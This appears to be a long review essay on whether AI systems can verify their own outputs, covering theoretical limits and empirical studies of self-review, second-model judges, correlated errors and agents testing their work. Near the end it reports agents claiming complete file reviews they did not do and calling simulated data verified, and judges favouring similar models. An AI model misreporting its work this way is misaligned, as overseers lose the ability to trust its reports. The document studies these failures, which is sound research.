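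In Young's example, "helpful" means either doing what users ask or serving their best interests. "Honest" means either not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions. "Privacy" means either not sharing data or not recording conversations. Doing what users ask requires a record of the conversation, so it is incompatible with not recording conversations. Actively correcting misconceptions requires "helpful" to mean serving users' best interests. Five of the eight combinations of meanings satisfy both constraints.

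The proof starts from 3-SAT, the standard problem of choosing which variables are true so that every clause in a list is true, where each clause has a form like "x or not-y or z". Young turns each variable into an ambiguous term and each clause into a constraint. A fast method for interpreting principles would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every other problem in NP. The interpretation problem is also in NP, because a proposed combination of meanings is quick to check. Together, these two facts make it NP-complete.

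The hard part is finding a consistent reading or showing that none exists. A system that has already settled on a reading can verify it quickly. The problem is just as hard for anyone else with the same list, so it isn't specific to self-verification.

A system could respond quickly to complex principles and still have checked them completely. Young infers that it could not, but NP-completeness concerns the worst cases as problems grow. Twenty ambiguous terms have about a million combinations of meanings, which an ordinary computer can try in about a second. In Young's example, each constraint links only two terms, and computer scientists have a fast method for problems of that kind, however long the list. Young does recommend writing principles in forms that are easy to check, such as "if this, then that" rules whose consequences a system can follow one at a time.

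The consistent readings may also disagree on the terms that matter for safety, as they do on all three terms in the example. Young suggests that a system in this position should stop or ask a person. It would lack the information to choose a reading, because the list of constraints doesn't show which one its writers meant.

### Total self-certifiers and self-models

Nova Spivack, a technology entrepreneur, publishes theorems with computer-checked proofs under the name Reflexive Reality. The main theorem in Spivack's *No AI Can Fully Verify Itself* is that a system able to represent its own computations cannot have a "total internal self-certifier" for any non-trivial property of its behaviour. Such a certifier would give the right verdict on every input. The proof uses the question "Will you output 'no' to this question?", which the certifier cannot answer correctly. Spivack extends the result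 to systems that modify themselves, for which no internal procedure can certify, for every possible change, whether it is good.

The theorem applies only to total programs, which must answer every question. It therefore allows a program whose only output is the true sentence "I never print the password".

The theorem does not support Spivack's further conclusion that a system's report of its own alignment is no evidence of alignment. The models that Kadavath and colleagues tested misjudged some of their own answers, but their verdicts still helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Spivack also says that the theorem does not constrain external verification. That may be true of the theorem as he words it, but he derives it from Turing's result, which applies to external checkers too. The computer check establishes that the theorem follows from its definitions but does not cover these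 conclusions about AI.

Reflexive Reality's *Representational Incompleteness* concerns a self-model that one can write as a table. Each row gives one state's picture of all the system's states. Here is a made-up example with three states, where each entry is a yes or a no:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As represented by state 1 | yes | no | yes |
| As represented by state 2 | no | no | yes |
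| As represented by state 3 | yes | yes | no |
| The diagonal, reversed | no | yes | yes |

The diagonal runs from the top left and reads yes, no, no. Reversing each entry gives the bottom row, which differs from the first row in the first column, the second row in the second, and the third row in the third. It therefore cannot be one of the three rows. Adding a state to represent it would also add a column, and the larger table's reversed diagonal would again be missing from its rows. The argument works for tables of any size, and diagonal arguments get their name from it. Spivack calls the theorem strictly more general than one the mathematician William Lawvere proved in 1969, but Lawvere's theorem covers Spivack's setting.

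Spivack infers that every self-model is incomplete and that this limits how fully anyone can interpret an AI system. With only three rows, the table must leave out at least five of the eight possible patterns of yes and no, but a missing row is a defect only if it describes something the system does. If no part of the system behaves like the reversed diagonal, the self-model may still be right about everything it needs to represent.

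### What a physical system can observe of itself

Fields, Glazebrook and Levin derive limits on self-knowledge from physics in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (2024). In their model, a system exchanges information with its surroundings only through a boundary. It interprets what it measures there using internal standards of comparison, much as we use a metre stick to measure length. They call these standards quantum reference frames.

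Building a frame generally takes more bits than the frame reads at the boundary. This has been taken to show that a system cannot use a frame to discover that frame's size or its full input–output behaviour. The same limit applies to the system's other frames and to those of any other system, so an outside observer has no advantage here.

Unlike Rice's theorem, this argument is about missing information, since the system cannot observe enough of itself. The part about size has a weak step. Fields and colleagues argue that the frame has too few bits to count its own parts, but recording a count takes far fewer bits than there are things to count. For example, ten bits can record any number up to 1,023. A system that can't inspect all its parts could still store the number of parts if it learned that number from another source.

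The part about behaviour is stronger. They relate it to Edward Moore's theorem that no finite series of tests can determine what an unknown black box does. A box that has responded correctly 1,000 times may contain a counter that changes its response on the 1,001st.

One claimed consequence of the theorem is that a neural network cannot represent whether it is in training or in use. This doesn't follow if the inputs differ between the two, because a network can respond to that difference. The theorem does allow systems to have models of themselves, but only as rough guides learned with help from the environment. A language model that reads its own technical documentation would be getting such help.

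### A checker that may answer "unknown"

The Busy Beaver problem shows how much a group of checkers can achieve when each may abstain. It concerns Turing machines, minimal computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. For machines with five states and two symbols, the table has only ten entries. The problem is to find the most steps that any of these machines takes before stopping when started on a blank tape. Proving the answer requires showing that every machine still running after that many steps will run forever.

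In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved that this value is 47,176,870. After leaving out redundant Turing machines, they had 181,385,789 to classify. They used programs called deciders, which return HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025, *Turing machines deciders, part I*). Each decider recognises a particular kind of behaviour, and any machine it cannot classify goes on to the next decider.

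The deciders left 13 machines unclassified, and contributors proved separately for each one that it runs forever. One of the 13 settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. A proof assistant checked the whole argument. So although no universal decider exists, the deciders and the individual proofs together classified every machine in the set correctly.

Larger machines can be much harder to classify. Blanchard and colleagues list some six-state machines that nobody had classified when their paper appeared. One machine with 25 states stops only if Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, is false. Another, with 748 states, stops only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. A theorem of Kurt Gödel implies that, unless those axioms are contradictory, they cannot prove that this machine runs forever.

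### Programs that are easier to certify

Developers can write programs that are easy to check rather than accept arbitrary ones. Melo and colleagues recommend building AI systems from parts that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that provably preserve it. They also describe a filter that runs a judging program on each output and replaces any output that fails with a harmless default. The filter works for any model that always finishes, because the judge assesses only one output at a time. But the guarantee is only as reliable as the judge, and an agent that acts repeatedly may do harm through a series of outputs that each pass.

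They also propose that AI systems should always halt, and say that this makes the systems' other properties decidable. That is true if the inputs also have a fixed maximum length, since a checker can then in principle try them all, though 300 bits of input already allow more possibilities than there are atoms in the observable universe. Without a maximum length, halting is not enough. For example, a program could take a number n, run some other program for n steps, and print the password if that program has stopped by then. It always halts, but it is safe only if the other program runs forever.

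Another approach is to require a certificate with each program. For a program that stops, the number of steps it takes is enough, because a checker can run it for that long and see whether it stops. Some programs that run forever have short proofs that they never stop, but not all such programs can have certificates that a fixed checker accepts. If they did, one could decide whether any program stops by trying possible certificates of both kinds in turn, which would contradict Turing's theorem.

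*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) contrasts a fixed verifier, which cannot certify all valid behaviour above a certain complexity, with a scheme in which each case comes with its own proof. Checking takes much less work under this scheme, because whoever supplies the case has to find the proof. But if the proofs must use a fixed set of axioms, the scheme will also reject some valid cases.

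In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that a checker can in principle verify a single finite system, but argues that a certificate can last only if the system has stopped changing its behaviour. This claim rests on a theorem that no procedure can predict, for every system, whether the system's next change to itself will preserve a given property. Individual systems can still have lasting certificates.

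Suppose a system must always output a nonzero number. Each change adds one to its output, except that 13 becomes 0. These rules meet the theorem's conditions, since a system that outputs 13 is safe now but unsafe after its next change. Yet a system that starts at 14 will output 15 after one change, 16 after two, and so on. It never stops changing, and it's easy to prove that it never outputs zero.

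Gumbau Mezquita also argues that one AI system cannot solve the problem by supervising another. A supervisor able to audit a general system must also be general, so it needs a supervisor too, and any finite chain of supervisors ends with one that is unverified. This argument depends on the supervisor having to work out for itself what the system below it will do. If that system must supply a proof before each change, the supervisor only has to check the proof, which a small fixed program can do.

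## A second model, or a fresh session, as the checker

Few of a language model's answers come with a proof that a small program could check. The usual substitute is to have a new session of the same model, or a different model, review the answer.

A new session keeps the model's weights but removes the earlier conversation, including any reasoning that led to the answer. Removing text can't add information about the answer, so if a model checks better in a new session, the old conversation must have kept it from using something it already had. Switching to a different model also changes the weights, which can add information. The second model may have learned that Obama was born in Honolulu when the first one outputs "Chicago". It may also lack facts that the first one has.

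### Reviewing in a fresh session

Tsui's models corrected errors in a user's message that they left uncorrected in their own replies, which gives some reason to hope that a new session would help. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song Tae-Eun tests this on tasks closer to everyday work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Song had the model plant five errors in each, such as a wrong fact, a contradiction or a missing function. The same model then reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions, and a program matched its findings to the 150 planted errors.

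| Review | What the reviewer sees | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New session | The piece alone | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Original session | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, with the request | The piece and the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | The conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

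Precision is the share of reported problems that match a planted error, recall is the share of planted errors the reviewer found, and F1 combines the two.

The only clear difference is between the top and bottom rows. Song initially reported that the new session beat all three alternatives. In a later version he dropped one run of the original-session review, because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Without that run, the new session leads a single review in the original session by 1.5 points, which is well within the noise. The new session scored 37.2% in the first run but 25.0% and 23.7% in the next two.

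The third row doesn't fit the idea that the old conversation biases the reviewer, because the reviewer in that row also started afresh yet scored below the one that had the whole conversation. But the matching program may have missed some correct findings in the new-session reviews, since it searches for Korean keywords and two thirds of those reviews in the first run were in English.

Brilliant also proposes using separate sessions to generate an answer and to judge it. He expects this to help most after long chains of reasoning, where early mistakes have had time to affect everything after them. He calls the proposal "an engineering heuristic, not a theoretical solution". His bound on self-critique assumes that the generator and the checker share blind spots, and a new session with the same weights may share all of them. His theory doesn't imply that deleting the conversation removes any.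 Song's pieces came from fixed prompts, so his experiment is probably weak evidence about very long conversations.

### What a different model finds

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, gave the same 30 pieces to GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. Seeing only the piece, GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of 32.1%, not significantly above Claude's 28.6% in a new session, but it found partly different errors. Song measured the overlap between two reviews as the number of errors both found divided by the number at least one found. Two reviews of the same kind by one model overlapped by 52% to 62%, and reviews by Claude and another model by 37% to 46%. Claude's reviews in the original session and in a new one overlapped by 60%, so a new session hardly changed which errors Claude found.

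One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two by Claude found 64. The two models' reviews were still far from independent. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, and 35 of these were the same, compared with about 24 expected by chance. On the 145 errors for which Song could compare the pairs, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76, nearly as many as the mixed pair's 82, so part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer.

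Using different weights also had a drawback. The other models raised 1,995 false alarms. By Song's keyword count, 136 of these were objections that a tool or feature Claude had mentioned did not exist, probably because the reviewer lacked a fact that the generator had.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, made a broader comparison, with 37 open models and nine tests ranging from Sudoku to general knowledge. They consider a solver that keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer. With unlimited attempts, its accuracy becomes the checker's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. The gain from checking is therefore

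checker's precision − solver's accuracy.

If a solver is right 70% of the time and 82% of the answers the checker accepts are right, the gain is 12 points. A checker that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate has a gain of zero.

Gains were largest when the checker came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked itself. They also shrank as the solver's and checker's own answers became more alike. Models that were better at solving were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family.

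There are other possible reasons besides shared blind spots. A strong model's own answers leave less room for improvement than those of the weaker models it also checked. Reasoning models also correct some errors as they work, which leaves fewer for a later check. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from the Qwen3 family.

In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) followed what happened after each rejection. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from Google, answered 100 olympiad problems. Different reviewers then judged the same answers, and each time a reviewer rejected an answer, Flash-Lite revised it once.

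| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 52% |
| The same model | 85% | 35% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI | 56% | 2% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 0% | 52% |

Here the model was too harsh on its own answers, whereas Lu and colleagues' stronger models were too lenient. It rejected 18 right answers. The solver repeated its answer in 15 of those cases and changed to a wrong answer in the other three, so the result would have been worse if it had changed its answer more often.

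gpt-oss-20b repaired 12 answers and spoiled none. Its lead over self-review (64% against 58%) could still be chance, and Tanveer counted 16 of its reviews as acceptances because they were unreadable, which lowers both of its rejection rates. Llama-3.1-8B could solve almost none of the problems itself, and its reviews did not change a single final answer. So a reviewer with different weights is of no use if it can't do the checking.

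### Models that make the same mistakes

Models from different companies often share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and on rating job applicants. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

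They then estimated what makes two models agree on wrong answers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to the rate of agreement, and a shared architecture added 7.6. On HELM, their estimates imply that two models one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 13.5 points more often than two average models, even if different companies made them.

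Some of this agreement would occur even between unrelated models. Certain wrong options are more tempting than others, so models would agree more often than if they chose at random. Answer keys also contain mistakes, which make up a larger share of the apparent errors of stronger models. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer to seven questions, and six of those questions had a faulty key or more than one right answer. Such cases were rare among the more than 12,000 questions.

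Shared errors distort grading. A judge that relies on its own knowledge will accept a wrong answer it would have given itself and reject a right answer it would have missed. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. The overrating was sometimes greater for weaker models from the judge's own developer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that err as they do. Their measure of similarity is

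κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that two models pick the same option, given the probabilities each assigns. Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would agree by chance on 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 65%, of questions. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is about 0.42.

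Nine judges then graded written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. The researchers controlled for accuracy, because more accurate models also tend to resemble a good judge, and still found correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

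### When another checker adds something

Mahran gives a rule for when adding an observer to a group helps. The group can tell two inputs apart if at least one member can, so a new member helps exactly when it can tell apart some pair that no existing member can.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 12 kg, and the answers to check are "12 kg", "12 km", "15 kg" and "15 km". A checker that redoes the arithmetic but ignores units accepts the first two. Adding more checkers of the same kind doesn't help, because they give the same verdicts. A checker that looks only at the unit accepts "12 kg" and "15 kg". Each kind of checker wrongly accepts one answer, but only "12 kg" passes both.

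The rule counts every distinction, relevant or not, so a checker that could tell only whether an answer was in italics would satisfy it without helping anyone find 12 kg. Mahran also counts copying as a way of telling inputs apart. A language model that can repeat its prompt therefore already separates every pair of answers, and by this rule a second model could never add anything. For language models, the rule is more useful if one applies it to their verdicts and asks whether the new checker rejects any wrong answers that the others accept.

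### Why ten checkers may count as three

Verdicts are noisy, so in practice people measure how strongly the checkers' errors go together. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two checkers, then n checkers carry about as much statistical information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, two checkers count as 1.3 and ten as 1.8, and no number of them can count as more than two. Three checkers with a correlation of 0.1 count as 2.5. This is why differences between checkers matter more than their number.

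Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.2 independent judges, and adding more models of the same kind could not raise the total above 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of these, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. However, people often disagree about these sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be readings that the models have in common but most annotators did not choose.

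Newer models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. On one dataset, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three judgments were worth only 1.4 independent ones. Errors were about as correlated among leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07.

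Adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority of the eleven was right only 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. The small models made different mistakes from the leading ones, but they also made mistakes much more often. The formula describes only how noisy the average verdict is, so a higher effective number does not guarantee a more accurate majority vote.

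One can measure the correlation between two checkers' errors by running both on items with known answers and comparing how often they err together with how often they would if their errors were independent. Two independent checkers that each err on 10% of items would both err on 1%. If they both err on 6%, the correlation is (0.06 − 0.01)/(0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.56. For a checker that judges one particular generator, the share of that generator's wrong answers it accepts is a more direct measure.

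An average can hide a weakness that only some checkers share. Hossain and colleagues altered reference answers in one dataset so that the majority was wrong more often on items where several judges shared a preference for a response because of its position. The measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the majority verdicts had become less reliable. It therefore helps to look at which items the checkers get wrong together as well as how many.

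### Checkers that see one another's answers

Discussion can make checkers agree even when they began with different views. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, had small open models answer multiple-choice questions, then showed them how a panel of peers had supposedly answered and asked again. When the whole panel gave the same wrong answer, models abandoned correct answers about 2.2 times as often as when the panel was mixed. The panels were invented, and the models saw only vote counts without arguments, so this ratio measures the effect of breaking up a false consensus, not the effect of using peers from different model families.

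A system could let models revise freely and then undo the harmful changes. Hu points out that a change away from an answer is harmful exactly when that answer was right, so a filter for harmful changes has to identify which first answers were right. A filter that uses only the model's own signals can do this no better than those signals allow. The best of them had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.89, depending on the model and the test. A filter that caught about 95% of the harmful changes also blocked most of the useful ones. Shifting activations along a direction related to correctness made models change their answers more or less often, but it affected harmful and useful changes about equally.

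Hu also let groups of models revise their answers over several rounds. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, groups reached the right consensus 71% to 100% of the time when most members started with the right answer, and at most 32% of the time when most started with a wrong one. Increasing the group size from six to 24 made no difference. Groups made up of three different models scored 60% to 66%, below their best member's 71% to 77%. That comparison doesn't show whether a mixed group beats a group of identical models of average ability.

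These results are compatible with the success of Song's mixed pair because the two set-ups combine verdicts differently. Song counted an error as found if either reviewer reported it. In Hu's groups, the majority could overrule the one member that was right, and on TruthfulQA it did so in at least 71% of the cases where a correct minority faced a wrong majority. However, if every objection counts, someone has to sort through all the reviewers' false alarms.

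Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, is more optimistic about networks of people and models that criticise one another. In his mathematical model, true claims dominate if peers have even a small chance of detecting each false claim. But if every member has learned that Obama was born in Chicago, they have almost no chance of detecting the error until someone checks a birth record.

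## Agents that test their own work

A model can check the birth record itself if it has tools. An agent is a language model that runs commands, opens files or calls other programs, and uses the results to choose its next step.

Suppose a user asks an agent for a program that adds up the amounts in a file of invoices. The agent writes one that expects amounts such as 1200.50. It would not find a mistake by rereading the program, because nothing in the request or the weights indicates how this company writes its amounts. When the agent runs the program, the program stops with an error message showing that it cannot convert "1.200,50" to a number. This message is an external signal, so it lets the agent detect a mistake that it could not find by rereading.

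However, the same model chooses what to run and reads the result. Suppose the agent's program skips every line it can't convert, then prints a total and no error. If the agent checks only that the program finishes and prints a number, the check can't distinguish this program from a correct one. A count of the skipped lines would expose the mistake if the agent asked for the count and paid attention to it.

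### What a passed check is worth

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how often each of these steps fails. They ran ten models three times each on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1, in which an agent works by typing commands into a computer. For each run, three language models identified when the agent first had a complete solution it could have submitted. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point on a fresh machine and ran the benchmark's official tests to find out whether the solution was right when the agent checked it.

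They defined the steps as follows:

- An agent starts a check if, after completing a solution, it gets evidence about it from the machine, for instance by running a test or printing a file. A remark that the work looks correct does not count.
- The check detects an error if the solution is wrong and the output shows a defect.
- The agent recovers if the check detected an error and the final solution passes the official tests.

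On average, agents started a check in 99.5% of cases. The checks detected 61.4% of the wrong solutions, and the agents recovered from 49.4% of the detected errors. A check counted as detecting an error if its output showed the defect, even if the agent overlooked it. The 61.4% therefore mostly reflects which tests the agents chose, and agents may have failed to recover from some errors because they overlooked the defect in the results.

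When a check reported a defect, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time. A pass meant much less, since only 51.5% of the solutions that passed were right. At the average rates, about 320 of 1,000 first solutions are right and 290 of these pass, but so do about 260 of the 680 wrong ones. Such a check removes about 0.19 of the 0.90 bits of uncertainty about whether the solution is right. The official tests remove all of it on an identical machine, so much of the missing information was probably within the agents' reach. (Some of those tests may cover details that the task description leaves open.)

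The strongest models did not detect the largest share of their errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 detected 50% of its wrong solutions, while the much weaker Qwen3.5-35B-A3B detected 72%. But 49% of GPT-5.5's first solutions were right, compared with 20% of the Qwen model's, so GPT-5.5's errors were probably harder to find. GPT-5.5 also recovered from 75% of the errors it detected, three times the Qwen model's rate.

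Average accuracy rose from 32% for the first solutions to 57% for the final ones, a much bigger gain than most models in the earlier tests got from rereading their answers. In one run, the open model GLM-5.2 had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a program that checks proofs. Its first attempt applied an equation in the wrong direction. Coq rejected the proof and reported the line and the two expressions that failed to match. The model then replaced that step with one that Coq accepted.

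### Learning to check from a stronger model

A common way to improve a weaker model is to train it on complete runs by a stronger one. Those runs show how to check the stronger model's solutions, but when the weaker model is used, it has to check its own solutions, which contain different mistakes.

Luo and colleagues therefore let the weaker model work until it had a complete solution. They then had GLM-5.2 take over the same session, with an instruction to check the solution, repair any defect and check again. They kept the successful runs, deleted the instruction, and trained the weaker model only on GLM-5.2's part. Each model trained on about 7,500 runs. The table gives the share of TerminalBench tasks solved on the first try.

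| Model | Before training | After training on complete GLM-5.2 runs | After training on GLM-5.2's checks of the model's own solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |

The new method also did less harm to performance on a separate benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which consists of bugs in real software. Training on complete runs lowered the smallest model's score from 62.0% to 36.1%, while the new method lowered it to 59.8% and raised the other two models' scores.

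Better checking explains only part of the gain. On average, 5.5 points came from better first solutions and 7.2 from what the models did afterwards. Whose mistakes the training data contains may also matter. In a comparison that varied only which model wrote the first solutions, Qwen3.5-9B reached 33.3% when trained on checks of its own solutions and 29.2% when trained on checks of GLM-5.2's. With three test runs each, the difference is suggestive but not conclusive.

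### Checkers that reject everything

An agent can also write its check as a program, which can then judge many solutions, such as candidates for a training set. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the instructions and environments for 222 tasks, such as cancelling a booking or fixing a bug. For each task, the model had to write a program that accepts every valid solution and rejects all others. The researchers then ran these programs on 1,566 valid and 3,427 invalid solutions that the models had not seen.

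Depending on the model, the programs rejected between 79% and 96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones. The best model under the common set-up, GPT-6 Astra, rejected 94.6% and accepted 67.4%.

Most of the wrong rejections came from programs that rejected every solution they judged. Such a program is sound, because it never accepts a wrong solution, but its verdicts can't distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones. In a separate batch of 222 checkers from GPT-6 Astra, between 68 and 75 rejected everything, depending on the settings, and these accounted for at least 93% of the wrong rejections.

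One of these programs judged a banking task. GPT-6 Astra had given it a list of permitted tools that left out a harmless query for looking up a customer's past disputes. All nine valid solutions used the query, so the program rejected them. The agent had tried the program on a solution of its own, but used up its 20 permitted executions without a successful test. Even a successful test would not have exposed the mistake, because the agent's solution didn't use the query either. The agent submitted the program anyway and acknowledged that the testing was incomplete.

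Yin and colleagues examined 16 checkers that imposed a condition the task did not require. For eight of them, no correct solution had passed during the agent's own testing. For the other eight, the agent's tests had passed, but only on solutions that happened to satisfy the unnecessary condition. For instance, two checkers rejected any bug fix that changed files in a certain folder, and the agent had tested them on fixes to files elsewhere. (The researchers chose these 16 to explain known failures, so the even split says nothing about how common each kind is.)

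The checker and its tests share this blind spot because the same mistaken assumption shaped both. Running more tests of the same kind would not remove it. Yin and colleagues suggest checking that a complete, correct solution passes, then changing something the task permits and checking that the solution still passes. They did not try this. More reasoning alone made little difference. At a higher effort setting, GPT-6 Astra's overall score changed by about a point or less, though the model used up its permitted executions far more often.

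### Checking with and without the finished files

A checker's tests also depend on what it has access to. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, compared checkers on spreadsheets, presentations and other files that agents had produced for 24 investment-banking tasks. Bankers had judged the work against 2,464 criteria. The researchers' own checker, Gandalf, is an agent that works in the same environment as the agent it checks and can open the files but not change them. Another checker, Archipelago, gets text extracted from the changed files. A third, AutoRubric, gets only the record of the agent's actions, including its commands and their output. The table gives the share of wrong verdicts for some of the properties.

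| Property | Gandalf (opens the files) | Archipelago (extracted text) | AutoRubric (record of actions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calculated figures are correct | 7.0% | 9.0% | 11.8% |
| Accounting conventions hold | 10.9% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Dates and periods are in order | 7.0% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Values match the source data | 4.8% | 5.3% | 5.9% |
| Fonts, colours and layout are right | 16.1% | 16.2% | 17.0% |
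| Figures agree across sheets and files | 15.4% | 14.5% | 14.1% |
| All criteria | 9.2% | 10.3% | 11.1% |

AutoRubric, which did not have the files, did worst relative to Gandalf on accounting conventions, calculated figures and the order of dates. Dücker and colleagues also attribute its errors about visual presentation to the missing files. But Gandalf could open the files and made such errors nearly as often, so visual presentation seems hard to judge with or without them.

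The overall gap is small, probably because the record includes the commands that created the files, and those commands largely determine the files' contents. AutoRubric therefore has most of the information, but it would have to work out what the commands produce without running them.

A checker can open the files and still judge poorly. Agent-as-a-Judge, a fourth checker, opens them in a fixed sequence of steps and was wrong 18.5% of the time. The right source of evidence also depends on the property. In a second collection, of personal-assistant tasks, a criterion might be that the agent sent a message, which a record of its actions shows but a snapshot of its files may not. On these tasks, Archipelago was wrong 21.8% of the time, compared with 7.6% for AutoRubric and 5.3% for Gandalf. These comparisons are between whole systems, which differ in more than their access to the files.

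### Evidence that agents do not use

New information improves an agent's verdict only if the agent uses it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to read the logs of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 runs, the log contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, but in 60 of those, no agent acted on it. In one run, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were simulated but still reported the gyms as verified.

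The sample exaggerates how often agents ignore evidence, because it contains only failures. If an agent acts on the evidence in time, the run may succeed and never enter the sample. The study also had no human labels to compare with the language model's reading of the evidence.

Wang and colleagues cite two figures from other papers that do not have this problem: in 68% of runs, agents skipped files they were asked to review, and they noticed a plausible wrong value in only 59% of trials.

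The figure on skipped files comes from Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked twelve models to review collections of documents or code small enough to fit in the model's prompt. A file counted as opened if the agent saw even one line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews the agent claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

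The agent's log lists the files it opened, so the information needed for an honest report was there, but the agent did not use it. An ordinary program could compare that log with the list of files.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and two from DeepSeek, worked on 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or trading shares. The agents treated a tool's response as a problem 91.3% of the time when it was an explicit error, and 58.8% of the time when it had the right format but the wrong content, such as a number 20% to 60% off.

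Agents reported a problem in 58.8% of trials with a planted wrong value, but also in 26.8% of trials with no planted fault, where the tools sometimes produced errors of their own. If agents would have reported problems at that same 26.8% rate regardless of the planted fault, they noticed only about 44% of the wrong values, compared with 88% of the explicit errors. Telling them to check each result did not help, and the reasoning models noticed fewer problems than their non-reasoning counterparts.

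An agent may miss some faults because the wrong value looks plausible, not because it is careless. If it has never seen the correct share price, it has nothing to compare with one that is 30% too high. Each fault occurred only once, so a second query would have returned the correct value, but the agent had little reason to make one.

### Knowing which rules a program can check

An agent also has to work out which requirements a test can settle. Suppose a rule tells a financial firm to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can compare the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) asks whether models can tell these two kinds of condition apart. Rhodes calls a condition decidable if a fixed procedure can settle it from stated facts without interpretation, which is a looser sense than Turing's.

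A model over-claims if it calls a condition decidable when checking it requires judgement. A program might then approve every disclosure that mentions a conflict, and nobody would review those approvals. The opposite mistake only wastes effort, because a model or a person judges something that a few lines of code could have settled.

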